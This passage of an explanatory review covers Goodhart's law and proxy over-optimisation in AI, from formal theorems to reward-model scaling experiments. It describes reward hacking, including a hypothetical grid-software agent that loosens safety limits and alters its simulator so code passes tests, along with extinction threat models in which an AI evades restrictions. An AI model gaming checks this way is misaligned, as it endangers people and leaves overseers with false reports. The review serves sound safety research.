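The content recommendation case does not quite fit Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as an example. The theorem requires a cost function that keeps falling as an attribute falls. The cost function in this case is a sum of squares, which rises as an attribute drops below zero, so lowering well-being from −1 to −2 would use up resources instead of freeing them. The system would stop lowering well-being at zero even without a floor, and true value would end at 14.1.

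### Neth's criticism of the compactness condition

Compactness doesn't show that an AI will make anyone worse off. The condition holds in the example of happiness and beauty, but if people start with 2 of each, worth 4, the AI raises the total to 4.25. Neth points out that they gain because there is a floor under beauty. If they start with 3 of each, worth 6, the same final state is a loss. Likewise, a platform that started at (2, 2, 3, 3), worth 10, would gain from the recommendation system that harms a platform worth 17.

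How bad the outcome can get depends on what the objective leaves out. Diversity in what a platform shows has a clear floor, because it cannot fall below zero. If the objective leaves out suffering, the floor may be very low, because a person's life can get far worse than one with nothing good in it.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any true value with a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than −1,000, the set of states worth at least −1,000 includes every state, even those where some attribute is arbitrarily low, so the set extends to infinity. But optimising a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth illustrates this by rescaling x + y with an S-shaped curve, so that every state has a value between 0 and 1. The rescaling doesn't change how people rank the states or what the AI does, but the compactness condition no longer holds.

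This second complaint is partly about what Theorem 2 was meant to prove. No AI can do unlimited harm by a measure that has a lower limit, so a theorem about unlimited harm cannot cover such measures. But people have good reason to worry about limited harm too, and Neth proposes two conditions that deal with it directly.

*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. By Theorem 1, every omitted attribute is at its floor in the AI's final state, so under Minimal Balance that state is never one of the best. Neth supports the condition by imagining the attributes as people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. A good settlement would probably give something to at least one of the people who were absent.

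*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present state. An AI that maximises the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing many more papers may be worth a slight loss of significance, but no number of entirely insignificant papers would make up for losing all the significant ones.

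The recommendation system satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). It fails Actual Balance as Neth words it, because with either diversity or well-being at zero and the other three attributes at 5.77, the platform is worth 17.3, slightly more than the 17 it started with. But the optimiser drives both diversity and well-being to zero, and the best possible state with both at zero is worth only 14.1. The argument therefore needs only a weaker condition, that the present is better than any state with all the omitted attributes at their minimum values.

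Whether even the weaker condition holds in real life depends on how good the present is. Neth reasons that the world is at least somewhat balanced, and that existing arrangements may have reasons that nobody has measured. This is persuasive for people who already live fairly well. But an AI that greatly raised the income of someone in extreme poverty and ignored everything else could still improve their life, at least for a long time.

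Neth's conditions also assume less about people's values than compactness does. Actual Balance requires only that people can say which states are better than others, not by how much. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best.

The size of the loss also matters, because finding out what people value takes resources. Neth measures the loss in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best possible state and the one the AI reaches, which for the recommendation system is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9. *Actual proxy loss* is the gap between the starting state and the one the AI reaches, here 17 − 14.1 = 2.9. If the designers could learn to measure and maximise true value using resources worth less than 5.9, they would do better to do that than to let the AI maximise the proxy.

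All these results are about the state the AI eventually reaches. They don't show how quickly it gets there, and things may improve for years before then, as they do in the first half of the table.

### Ways to avoid the harm

Neth argues that consistent preferences guarantee almost nothing, since an AI with perfectly consistent preferences could still kill everyone. People might hope that such an AI would need no written objective, and therefore no proxy, because decision theory shows that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximising some utility function.

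Another approach is to keep updating the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if people update it often enough. But people must know how much each attribute matters at each stage, and Neth objects that they used a proxy in the first place because they couldn't measure everything. Using several proxies at once has a similar weakness, since all of them may miss the same attribute.

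Neth's most modest suggestion is to "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the AI optimise it, and stop as soon as things start getting worse. Then they try to build a better proxy and start again. They don't need to measure every attribute, or even know how good things are, as long as they can tell whether things are improving. The method isn't guaranteed to reach the best state, or to improve anything, because true value may fall from the start.

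Stopping the recommendation system at the right moment would preserve a true value of 20, but that moment is hard to spot. As ad revenue and engagement quality rise from 5 to 6, the proxy rises by 20% and true value falls by less than 3%. Designers who can barely measure community well-being would probably think the system was succeeding. Neth adds that harm may appear only after a delay, and that people may not know whether the AI or something else caused it. To stop the system, people also need the AI to let them switch it off.

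### An AI that cares somewhat about what its objective omits

The AI in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model optimises only its proxy and stops only when it can't increase it further. Shah has questioned this sort of assumption, saying that an expected utility maximiser is not a great model of what AI systems will be like by default. Training might also give an AI some concern for things its evaluators never check.

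Wang and Huang (2026) study an AI of this mixed kind in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They adapt an economic theory from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) about workers whose jobs have several parts, some easier to measure than others. Workers paid by the measurements, such as teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, shift effort towards the parts that are easier to measure. Wang and Huang's AI likewise divides a fixed amount of effort between many aspects of quality, and its evaluators check only some of them.

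A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how strongly the evaluation influences the AI's behaviour. If an aspect is truly worth w and the evaluation rewards it at rate r, the AI gives it a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w. For an unchecked aspect, r is 0, so the weight is only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that the AI never puts more effort into unchecked aspects than the best allocation would, and generally puts in less. Unlike in Theorem 1, that effort need not fall to the minimum.

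The recommendation example shows how much difference partial concern can make. If each attribute equals the square root of the effort spent on it, a total effort of 100 also limits the sum of the squares to 100. Suppose all four attributes have a true weight of 1, and the evaluation rewards ad revenue and engagement quality at that same rate.

| λ | Weight on diversity and well-being | Final true value |
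|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 19.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 17.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 14.1 |

An AI that gives the unchecked attributes half their proper weight loses only a twentieth of the achievable value, and one that gives them a quarter of their proper weight still ends up slightly above the starting value of 17. So the harm in this example comes mostly from giving those attributes almost no weight.

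Work on one aspect of quality can also improve another. Careful reasoning, for instance, tends to make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so evaluators who check only accuracy also get somewhat more coherent answers. Wang and Huang accept that this reduces the distortion, but some distortion remains unless every unchecked aspect rises and falls with something that evaluators check.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents gain more tools, because using tools together creates new ways to do a job badly. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, while developers' evaluation effort is unlikely to grow as fast, so the share of quality that evaluators check would shrink towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion grows without bound, but this does not follow from their model. With square-root returns, equal weights and λ = 0.5, quality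 is about 5% below the best possible when one aspect out of two is checked, but only about 0.5% below when one out of 101 is checked, because the extra effort spent on the checked aspect takes very little from each of the other hundred. More tools would do greater harm if they also led the AI to put less weight on unchecked work.

### Objectives that include everything but weigh it wrongly

Even if people listed everything they value, the AI would still need to know how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. Cross and colleagues use the term *tradeoff proxy* for an objective that rises with every attribute people care about, as true value does, but may trade one attribute for another at different rates than true value would.

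In their simplest example, true value is 2a + b, but the AI maximizes the proxy a + 2b. How much value this loses depends on which combinations of a and b are possible. If a + b can be at most 10 and neither can be negative, people would choose 10 of a, worth 20 to them. The AI chooses 10 of b, worth only 10 to them, so half the value is lost. If the limit is instead that a² + b² can be at most 100, the AI chooses about 4.5 of a and 8.9 of b. That is worth 17.9, compared with a best possible 22.4, so only a fifth of the value is lost.

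The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that if attributes cannot grow or shrink without limit, some tradeoff proxy will lead an AI to the state on this frontier that people like least. Listing everything that matters therefore protects people only to the extent that the worst state on the frontier is acceptable.

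One example is an AI that runs a restaurant with a fixed budget for ingredients. Its designers have trained it to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. Expensive ingredients mean fewer but better meals. The frontier contains every way of spending the budget in which neither goal can be improved without worsening the other. One of these options serves as many meals as possible and gives up customer satisfaction entirely. This option scores highest on some proxies that increase with both meals and satisfaction, so an AI optimizing such a proxy would choose it even if the owner wanted a compromise.

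Including every attribute still protects against waste. The restaurant AI would never throw away its ingredients, because then it would serve fewer meals and please nobody. So it cannot produce the worst outcome, in which the restaurant serves no meals and has no satisfied customers. Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible outcome only if there is a possible state such that every other state is better in some attribute and worse in another. They consider this possible but not very natural.

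They prove that harmful tradeoff proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. The definition of a tradeoff proxy covers both tiny and reasonable weights. In the recommendation example, an AI that gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight would lose little, while one that gave them a hundredth of it would end at 14.3, almost as bad as leaving them out.

A small error in weighting can still do great harm if the AI has to give something up to reach its real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for an AI whose objective attaches a little value to a means as well as to the end it serves. In an invented example, an AI runs a charity and earns 100 points for each vaccination campaign. After each campaign, the charity needs about 1,000 days to raise money for the next. Money in the bank has no value in itself, but the designers add 5 points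 for every day the charity has enough for a campaign. Running campaigns earns the AI about 0.1 points a day, plus 5 points on the occasional day with full funds. Keeping the money earns 5 points every day, so the AI never runs a campaign.

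## How accurate the model of values would have to be

If an incomplete model of human values is dangerous, one plan is to have an AI study people for years without changing anything, and give it the power to act on its value model only after the model passes a strict test. Society would then not need to change gradually. Whether this plan could work depends on how accurate the model has to be, which two teams tried to determine mathematically in 2026. Cross and colleagues asked how closely a value model must agree with people before unlimited optimisation is safe, and Marklund and colleagues asked how much information designers would have to supply. Both reached pessimistic answers that depend heavily on their assumptions.

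### One wrong state can be enough

In Cross and colleagues' simplest case, the world has a finite number of possible states, and people give each one a value between 0, the worst imaginable, and 1, the best. An AI passes the test if it values at most a share β of the states differently from people. It then optimises without limit. Its value model is *catastrophic* if the expected true value then always approaches that of the worst possible state, wherever the world starts and however the AI optimises.

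In one example, two trains are approaching a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People would like both trains to go straight on. An unnecessary turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| What the trains do | Value to people | AI's value model |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
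| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The AI rates three of the four states correctly but wrongly rates the crash highest. If all four states start equally likely and the AI is a Boltzmann optimiser, the chance of a crash rises from 25% with no optimisation to 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and over 99.99% at k = 100.

The table also shows how the proof works. The proof builds a catastrophic model by keeping all of people's values except the lowest, which it changes to 1. So if there are N states and people consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic model can pass any test that permits even one error (any β of 1/N or more). A junction with 20 switches has more than a million states, and the test would have to establish that the AI is right about every one.

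The requirement is looser if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic model then has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one, because otherwise the AI might settle on a state that really is perfect. For values that take at least three different levels, such a model can pass only if β is at least (P + 1)/N, where P is the number of perfect states. If people gave "both go straight" a value of 1, a single error could no longer make a crash certain, but it could still make one likely. If the AI also rated the crash at 1, the two states would tie for the highest rating, and a Boltzmann optimiser that started from equal chances would end up crashing the trains half the time.

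### The thin spike

Most things people care about come in degrees, and a sensible test would forgive small errors. Cross and colleagues' continuous case allows for both. A state is a point in a space with any number of dimensions, and its value varies continuously from 0 to 1. The AI passes if its value model has less than a β chance of being wrong by more than α at a randomly chosen state. Some catastrophic value model will pass however small the testers make α and β, and whatever people value.

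The proof shows how to build one:

1. Start with people's true values.
2. Trim the highest and lowest values by no more than α/2, so that no state scores quite 1 or quite 0.
3. At the worst state, add a thin spike that rises to 1.
4. Somewhere else, add a thin spike that falls to 0, because the model requires scores to cover the whole range.
5. Make both spikes so thin that a random state falls inside one with a probability below β.

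The worst state now has the only perfect score, so unlimited optimisation leads there.

A model can pass this test and still lead an AI to choose a nearly worthless state, as an invented example shows. Suppose each state is a number x between 0 and 1, and its true value is x. The testers draw states uniformly and require the model's score to be within 0.02 of the true value on more than 99.9% of them. The model scores each state at x, limited to between 0.01 and 0.99, except for an upward spike 0.0003 wide at x = 0 and a downward spike 0.0006 wide in the middle. The spikes cover only 0.09% of states, so the model passes. An AI that picks the highest-scoring of 100 random states will get one worth about 0.99 on average. If it picks from a million, about 95% of the time it will get a state from the tip of the upward spike, which is worth almost nothing.

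Testers could catch this particular model by checking the worst state, but only if they knew which state that was. Even then, a model with a spike right beside that state could pass the check and do nearly as much damage.

### Rare errors and small errors

Both tests limit how often the value model is badly wrong. A limit on how wrong it can ever be would give much better protection. Suppose the model's score is within ε of true value at every state the AI could bring about. Call the state with the highest score A and the truly best state B. Then:

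true(A) ≥ score(A) − ε ≥ score(B) − ε ≥ true(B) − 2ε

A value model doesn't have to be perfect. If its error is never more than 0.05, the AI's choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best possible, however strongly the AI optimises. But in *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* (2026), a plain-language account, Cross's team doubts that anyone could guarantee a limit like this, because a change in one tiny region can break it. Testing a sample of states can show that large errors are rare, but not that there are none.

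As with tradeoff proxies, Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic models exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They call the spiked model "not particularly natural" and expect most natural models that pass a strict test to serve people well. There is some reason to agree, since machine learning tends to favour simple functions, and people's true values are simpler without a spike added.

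Turning that into a probability is hard. A *simplicity prior* gives higher probability to functions that shorter computer programs can produce, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the spiked model. According to *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* (2026), a follow-up to the paper, the choice of prior can make catastrophe as likely or as unlikely as one wants. A useful estimate would have to start from the functions that real training methods tend to produce.

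### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues measure the required accuracy in bits of information rather than in errors. In their model, designers convey what they want through a message of limited length, such as a set of choices between pairs of outputs. The AI builds a fixed objective from the message, learns how its environment works, and then does whatever scores highest on that objective.

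Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective might change the world beyond recognition. On a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1, they assume that maximising an arbitrary objective would typically produce outcomes worth close to 0, and that doing nothing useful is worth much more. They set a safety threshold between these two values and count anything below it as a catastrophe.

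Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum length for the message:

bits needed ≥ KL term / attainability

*Attainability* is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might turn out to be in. Where outcomes differ, the formula uses the most attainable one. The KL term is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability t, the safety threshold. The other lands heads with probability b, a baseline equal to the average value of pursuing an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation:

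KL term = t·log₂(t/b) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

To see the reason for dividing by attainability, suppose the family sends its dinner program to a restaurant nobody has been to. If each menu offers only one in a million of all possible dishes, telling the program about one good dish is almost useless, because the restaurant probably doesn't serve it. The family needs a list of good dishes long enough to include something from whatever menu turns up. Marklund and colleagues call such a list a contingency plan.

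They prove a special case by sorting all possible outcomes at random into groups, only one of which will be attainable. Suppose there are a million groups, and 1% of outcomes are safe. An objective that contains no information about people's values will lead to a safe outcome 1% of the time. To raise that to 50%, the designers must supply at least 2.33 bits of information per group on average. The designers don't know which group will be attainable, and in this model information about one group doesn't help with another, so they have to supply information about all million.

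The 2.33 comes from a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01:

0.5·log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33

With an attainability of one in a million, the designers need at least 2.33 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, roughly the size of a short novel in plain text. A choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, so they would need at least 2.33 million choices, which a large company could collect. With an attainability of one in 10^15, they need about 290 terabytes, or nearly 300,000 choices from every person alive.

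| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 23 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 0.09 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.000000001 | 1 in a million | 1.7 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 10^15 | 290 terabytes |

The baseline has a fairly small effect on the requirement. Lowering it from a tenth to a billionth makes the requirement about 19 times larger. Attainability has a proportional effect, and nobody has measured it. The theorem therefore shows that a safe objective needs an impractical amount of information if attainability is low enough and the other assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that these conditions are met.

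### Whether those assumptions are realistic

Marklund and colleagues argue that attainability is very low in practice. For a coding agent, they define an outcome as a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that each record might take terabytes to describe, and that the contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of them because an agent could hardly ever produce one exact record.

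That estimate is far larger than those in the table, and it treats safe records as extraordinarily rare. They may be, since almost every possible string of data is random noise, but designers could reject nearly all of that noise with one general rule instead of ruling out each string separately. Theorem 1 does not allow for such rules because it assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Under this assumption, an AI that learned that a blackout on Monday is bad could infer nothing about a blackout on Tuesday.

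The independence assumption matters a good deal for the coding agent that manages an electricity grid's software. Its objective is to minimize outages and write code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI reduces their number by loosening the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Designers can forbid any such trick they think of, but there are too many to list in advance. An AI that understood why people want a reliable grid would recognize what is wrong with most of these tricks without a list.

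Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limit and prove a second theorem that partly addresses it. They sort outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and the values of different groups are unrelated. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now means the chance that the AI can reach a given group. They argue that this chance may be as small as before, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

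This is reasonable for groups of nearly identical outcomes but less so for broad ones. A competent agent could almost always keep the grid running roughly as it does now. If it could reach that group of outcomes in nine environments out of ten, the minimum would fall to 2.6 bits. But the outcomes in that group are not all equally good, because it includes a grid with the same number of outages and dangerously loose safety limits. Someone would have to draw the group's boundaries more carefully, and the theorem's minimum doesn't include the information needed to do that.

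The theorem also assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good, and that designers write the objective without knowing what will be attainable. Real designers know a lot about what will be attainable. In the special case with a million groups, designers who knew which group was attainable might need only 2.33 bits instead of 2.33 million. But Marklund and colleagues have in mind an AI far more capable than its designers. Designers would know least about what such an AI could attain, because it could do things they had never considered.

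Finally, the result assumes that the AI's objective is fixed before it learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect an AI that keeps updating its objective to need less information at the start, and they prove that even a little information can be useful if the AI's capabilities are limited enough. Their result counts mainly against the plan of learning values first and then optimising without restraint.

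### How well trained models generalise

The two papers consider extreme cases. The spiked model is right almost everywhere and as wrong as possible in one place, and under Theorem 1 an AI can't generalise from one outcome to another. Trained networks don't closely resemble either case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* accepts that they often do well on new inputs that share an underlying structure with their training data, sometimes because they have learned general mechanisms and not just surface patterns. Human values have plenty of structure to learn. Anyone who knows that people dislike pain, boredom and humiliation can guess what they would think of many situations that nobody has described.

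But training never produces exactly the intended objective, even if designers specify it perfectly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* sets out three standard sources of error, which the family's free-time program can illustrate:

- *Approximation error* occurs because a model can represent only some functions. No straight line matches a curved value function, however much data the program has.
- *Estimation error* occurs because the data are a limited sample of the conditions the model will face. The family's ratings came only from weeks with 0 to 2 planned hours.
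- *Optimisation error* occurs because training stops before it finds the best model available. Even a straight line can have the wrong slope if the program stops adjusting it too soon.

None of the three errors can be negative, so they can't cancel out, and the trained model is exactly right only if all three are zero. In practice, all three are above zero. Larger networks reduce the first, more data reduces the second and more computation reduces the third, but only unlimited resources would eliminate them.

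By the inequality above, a value model with small errors at every reachable state would be safe enough for most purposes. The danger depends on how large the errors become in unfamiliar states. Estimation error is the most worrying kind here because models that agree on the data can differ widely elsewhere, as with the three formulas that fitted the family's ratings.

Something like the thin spike also occurs in practice. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined a leading reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate an AI's output. The network gave low scores to random gibberish, but it scored gibberish found by an optimiser above sensible answers by OpenAI's GPT-5. A random sample would have suggested that the network could recognise nonsense. Human readers can easily spot the gibberish, so this is a failure of the network and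 not a hard question about values. It took a deliberate search to find the high-scoring gibberish, but a strong optimiser searches in much the same way.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI. It relies partly on proofs by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and others that, for particular families of probability distributions, the result of strong optimisation depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extremely good outcomes. The paper argues that extreme errors are probably more common, since an error can grow along any dimension that the objective leaves unconstrained. This argument rests on the number of ways to go wrong, so it would be weaker if a network's errors along those dimensions were small.

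Studying human values for a long time before acting would therefore help, perhaps a great deal, but it would be hard to know when the AI had studied them enough. The AI could gather a wider range of evidence by asking people about imagined societies as well as real ones. However, people might judge a description of a society differently from how they would feel living in it. Their answers would be least reliable for the societies that a strong optimiser is most likely to seek out.

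### Why simple models may be unable to settle the question

It is hard to infer what would happen to a society from theorems about four railway states or a million random groups. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a mathematical model would need in order to be informative about the most extreme version of the worry. They call this version *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursues it to the extreme, leads to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true.

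Their rocket example illustrates the method. Alice points a rocket at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stays still can't help them decide who is right, however precise it is, because it leaves out the movement Bob is worried about. A model that includes the movement might help even if it is inaccurate in other ways.

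Kovarik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the usual argument for extinction, in which an AI with a slightly wrong goal dismantles things people need and gets around any restrictions on it. A model that could test this argument would have to meet several conditions:

- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" must be built out of smaller parts. If the AI simply has a button marked "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of defining the word.
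- The AI must be able to modify or take apart almost anything in the environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have some way around restrictions, such as persuading other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or using possibilities its designers didn't know about.
- Whoever built the model must have tried to make it reasonably true to life.

To prove anything with the model, experts would also have to work out the AI's best strategy in it, and each of the other conditions makes that harder. The real world meets all the other conditions, but nobody can work out the best strategy there. The models people can solve usually leave out something essential. The railway example, for instance, treats the crash as a predefined state with a number assigned to it and includes nothing the AI could take apart. It can show that rare errors may be decisive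 under strong optimisation, but not whether a real AI would make such errors or what it would do about people who tried to correct them.

The hypothesis is hard to test by experiment, because a direct test might require building the kind of AI that would be dangerous if the hypothesis were true. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk, if it exists. In that case, a lack of proof is only weak evidence that AI is safe, and a theorem about a simple model doesn't provide strong evidence of doom either. The researchers are more hopeful about dividing the question into parts that could be studied separately with manageable models. They also point out that the hypothesis concerns optimisation without limit, which real AI may never achieve.

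## Over-optimisation measured in trained AI systems

Experiments can show how often trained systems over-optimise and how much they lose when they do, which theorems about invented worlds cannot. The experimenter needs both the proxy score that the system optimises and a true score that plays no part in the optimisation. Nobody can measure human values directly, so experimenters replace the true score with a larger model's verdict, a simulator's internal records, or questions with known answers. The choice of substitute affects how much anyone should trust the result.

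### A larger model in place of people

Most later work starts from the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), made at OpenAI. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model chose the better answer in each of about 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to train and check smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which served as proxies. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

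One of their two methods was *best-of-n* selection. The language model writes n answers to the same question, and the system returns the one the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence from the model's ordinary behaviour is then log n − (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For n = 1,000, the divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats.

One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too.

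### The two fitted curves

Single questions give erratic results like these, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves. Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting score at zero. Their formulas for the gold score are:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 candidate answers to reach. The whole gain is lost at 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates. Using ten times as many candidates as the peak requires therefore loses little of the gain.

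In reinforcement learning, each training step starts from the result of the previous one, and KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gains and losses, so a safe number of nats for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

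The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula had no such advance test, and it must be wrong very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. That paper used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers as a substitute for their true quality.

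Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise cannot make the true score rise to a peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when answers are unlike those the proxy learned from.

### How much larger reward models and more data help

Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters left the peak at almost the same KL divergence.

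Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each one with up to 8,192 candidate answers per question. For each proxy, they recorded the largest true gain at any number of candidates.

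This peak gain rose in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A formula using log M without the square root did about as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Under both formulas, returns diminish sharply. Raising M from 600 to 300,000, or 500 times as much data, raises the square root of log M only from 2.53 to 3.55. The pattern held when the researchers made the judgements noisy enough to reverse a third of them.

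Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, σ is how much answers vary in true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Stronger optimisation can raise the limit while K is smaller than the data term, but after that only more data can. If M is 300,000 and p is one in a thousand, the data term is 6.4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,600 candidates. With ten times as many comparisons, a system could usefully choose from ten times as many candidates, but the limit on the gain would rise by only 17%.

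Like Marklund and colleagues' theorem, this proof assumes that knowing the value of one answer doesn't help predict the value of another. Real reward models do generalise between answers, but the formula still fitted them, which makes it more believable than the proof alone would. However, the researchers tested it only with a model as the judge, and they reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training the language model. They also compared only answers that the unoptimised model had written. The result therefore applies to collecting more evidence from the same conditions, and evidence from new conditions might be more useful.

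### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

In a simulator, the experimenter defines the true reward and the program calculates it, so no judge is needed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They made the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger and recorded both the proxy reward and the true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them.

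In the traffic simulation, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The goal was to shorten the average journey, but the agent was trained to maximise a proxy, average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. Average speed rose because the far more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the average journey took much longer because some passengers never arrived. This behaviour was hard to predict from the smaller agents' results.

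In the epidemic simulation, an agent set the level of social distancing, and its proxy reward penalised harm to health and the economy but not political backlash. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals filled up. This kept both illness and restrictions low overall, but it would probably have angered people who saw no reason for the rules. Many epidemiologists might call this good policy, so whether true reward fell depends on the weight the experimenters gave to political backlash.

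Pan and colleagues sort their proxies by the kind of mistake each contains. True reward fell as networks grew for one of the four proxies that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and for four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in only part of the system. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference fits the earlier finding that omissions tend to do more harm than moderately wrong weights. One of the wrongly weighted proxies, in the Atari game, did no harm as networks grew but lowered true reward when training went on for longer, so an experiment that varied only network size would have missed the harm.

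In most of the settings, the proxy and true rewards remained positively correlated even after the agent had learned to exploit the difference between them, so a proxy can fail despite a positive correlation. Comparing a new agent's behaviour with that of a trusted one did not reliably expose the problem either, because each detector the researchers tried performed poorly on at least one task.

### When to stop

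In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for a point at which to stop optimising a proxy before true reward falls. They generated thousands of small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses square by square, and gave each one a true reward and a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

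Their explanation is geometric, and a walker in a fenced field illustrates it. The walker wants to get as far north as possible but has instructions to go north-east. At first, going north-east also takes them north. Then they reach a fence that runs 20° south of due east. Each metre they walk along it still takes them 0.42 metres to the north-east, but it also takes them 0.34 metres south. The field represents everything the agent could do, and the fences represent the limits on what is possible. North-east is the direction of the proxy, and north is the direction of the true reward.

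The slower progress along the fence is the signal to stop. Suppose the walker knows that the true direction is within 45° of north-east. The rule is to stop once progress north-east per metre walked drops below the sine of that angle, 0.71, so the walker stops at the fence without having to measure true reward. However, the true direction might have been east, which is also within 45° of north-east. Following the fence would then have gained 0.94 metres for each metre walked, and the walker would have missed that gain by stopping.

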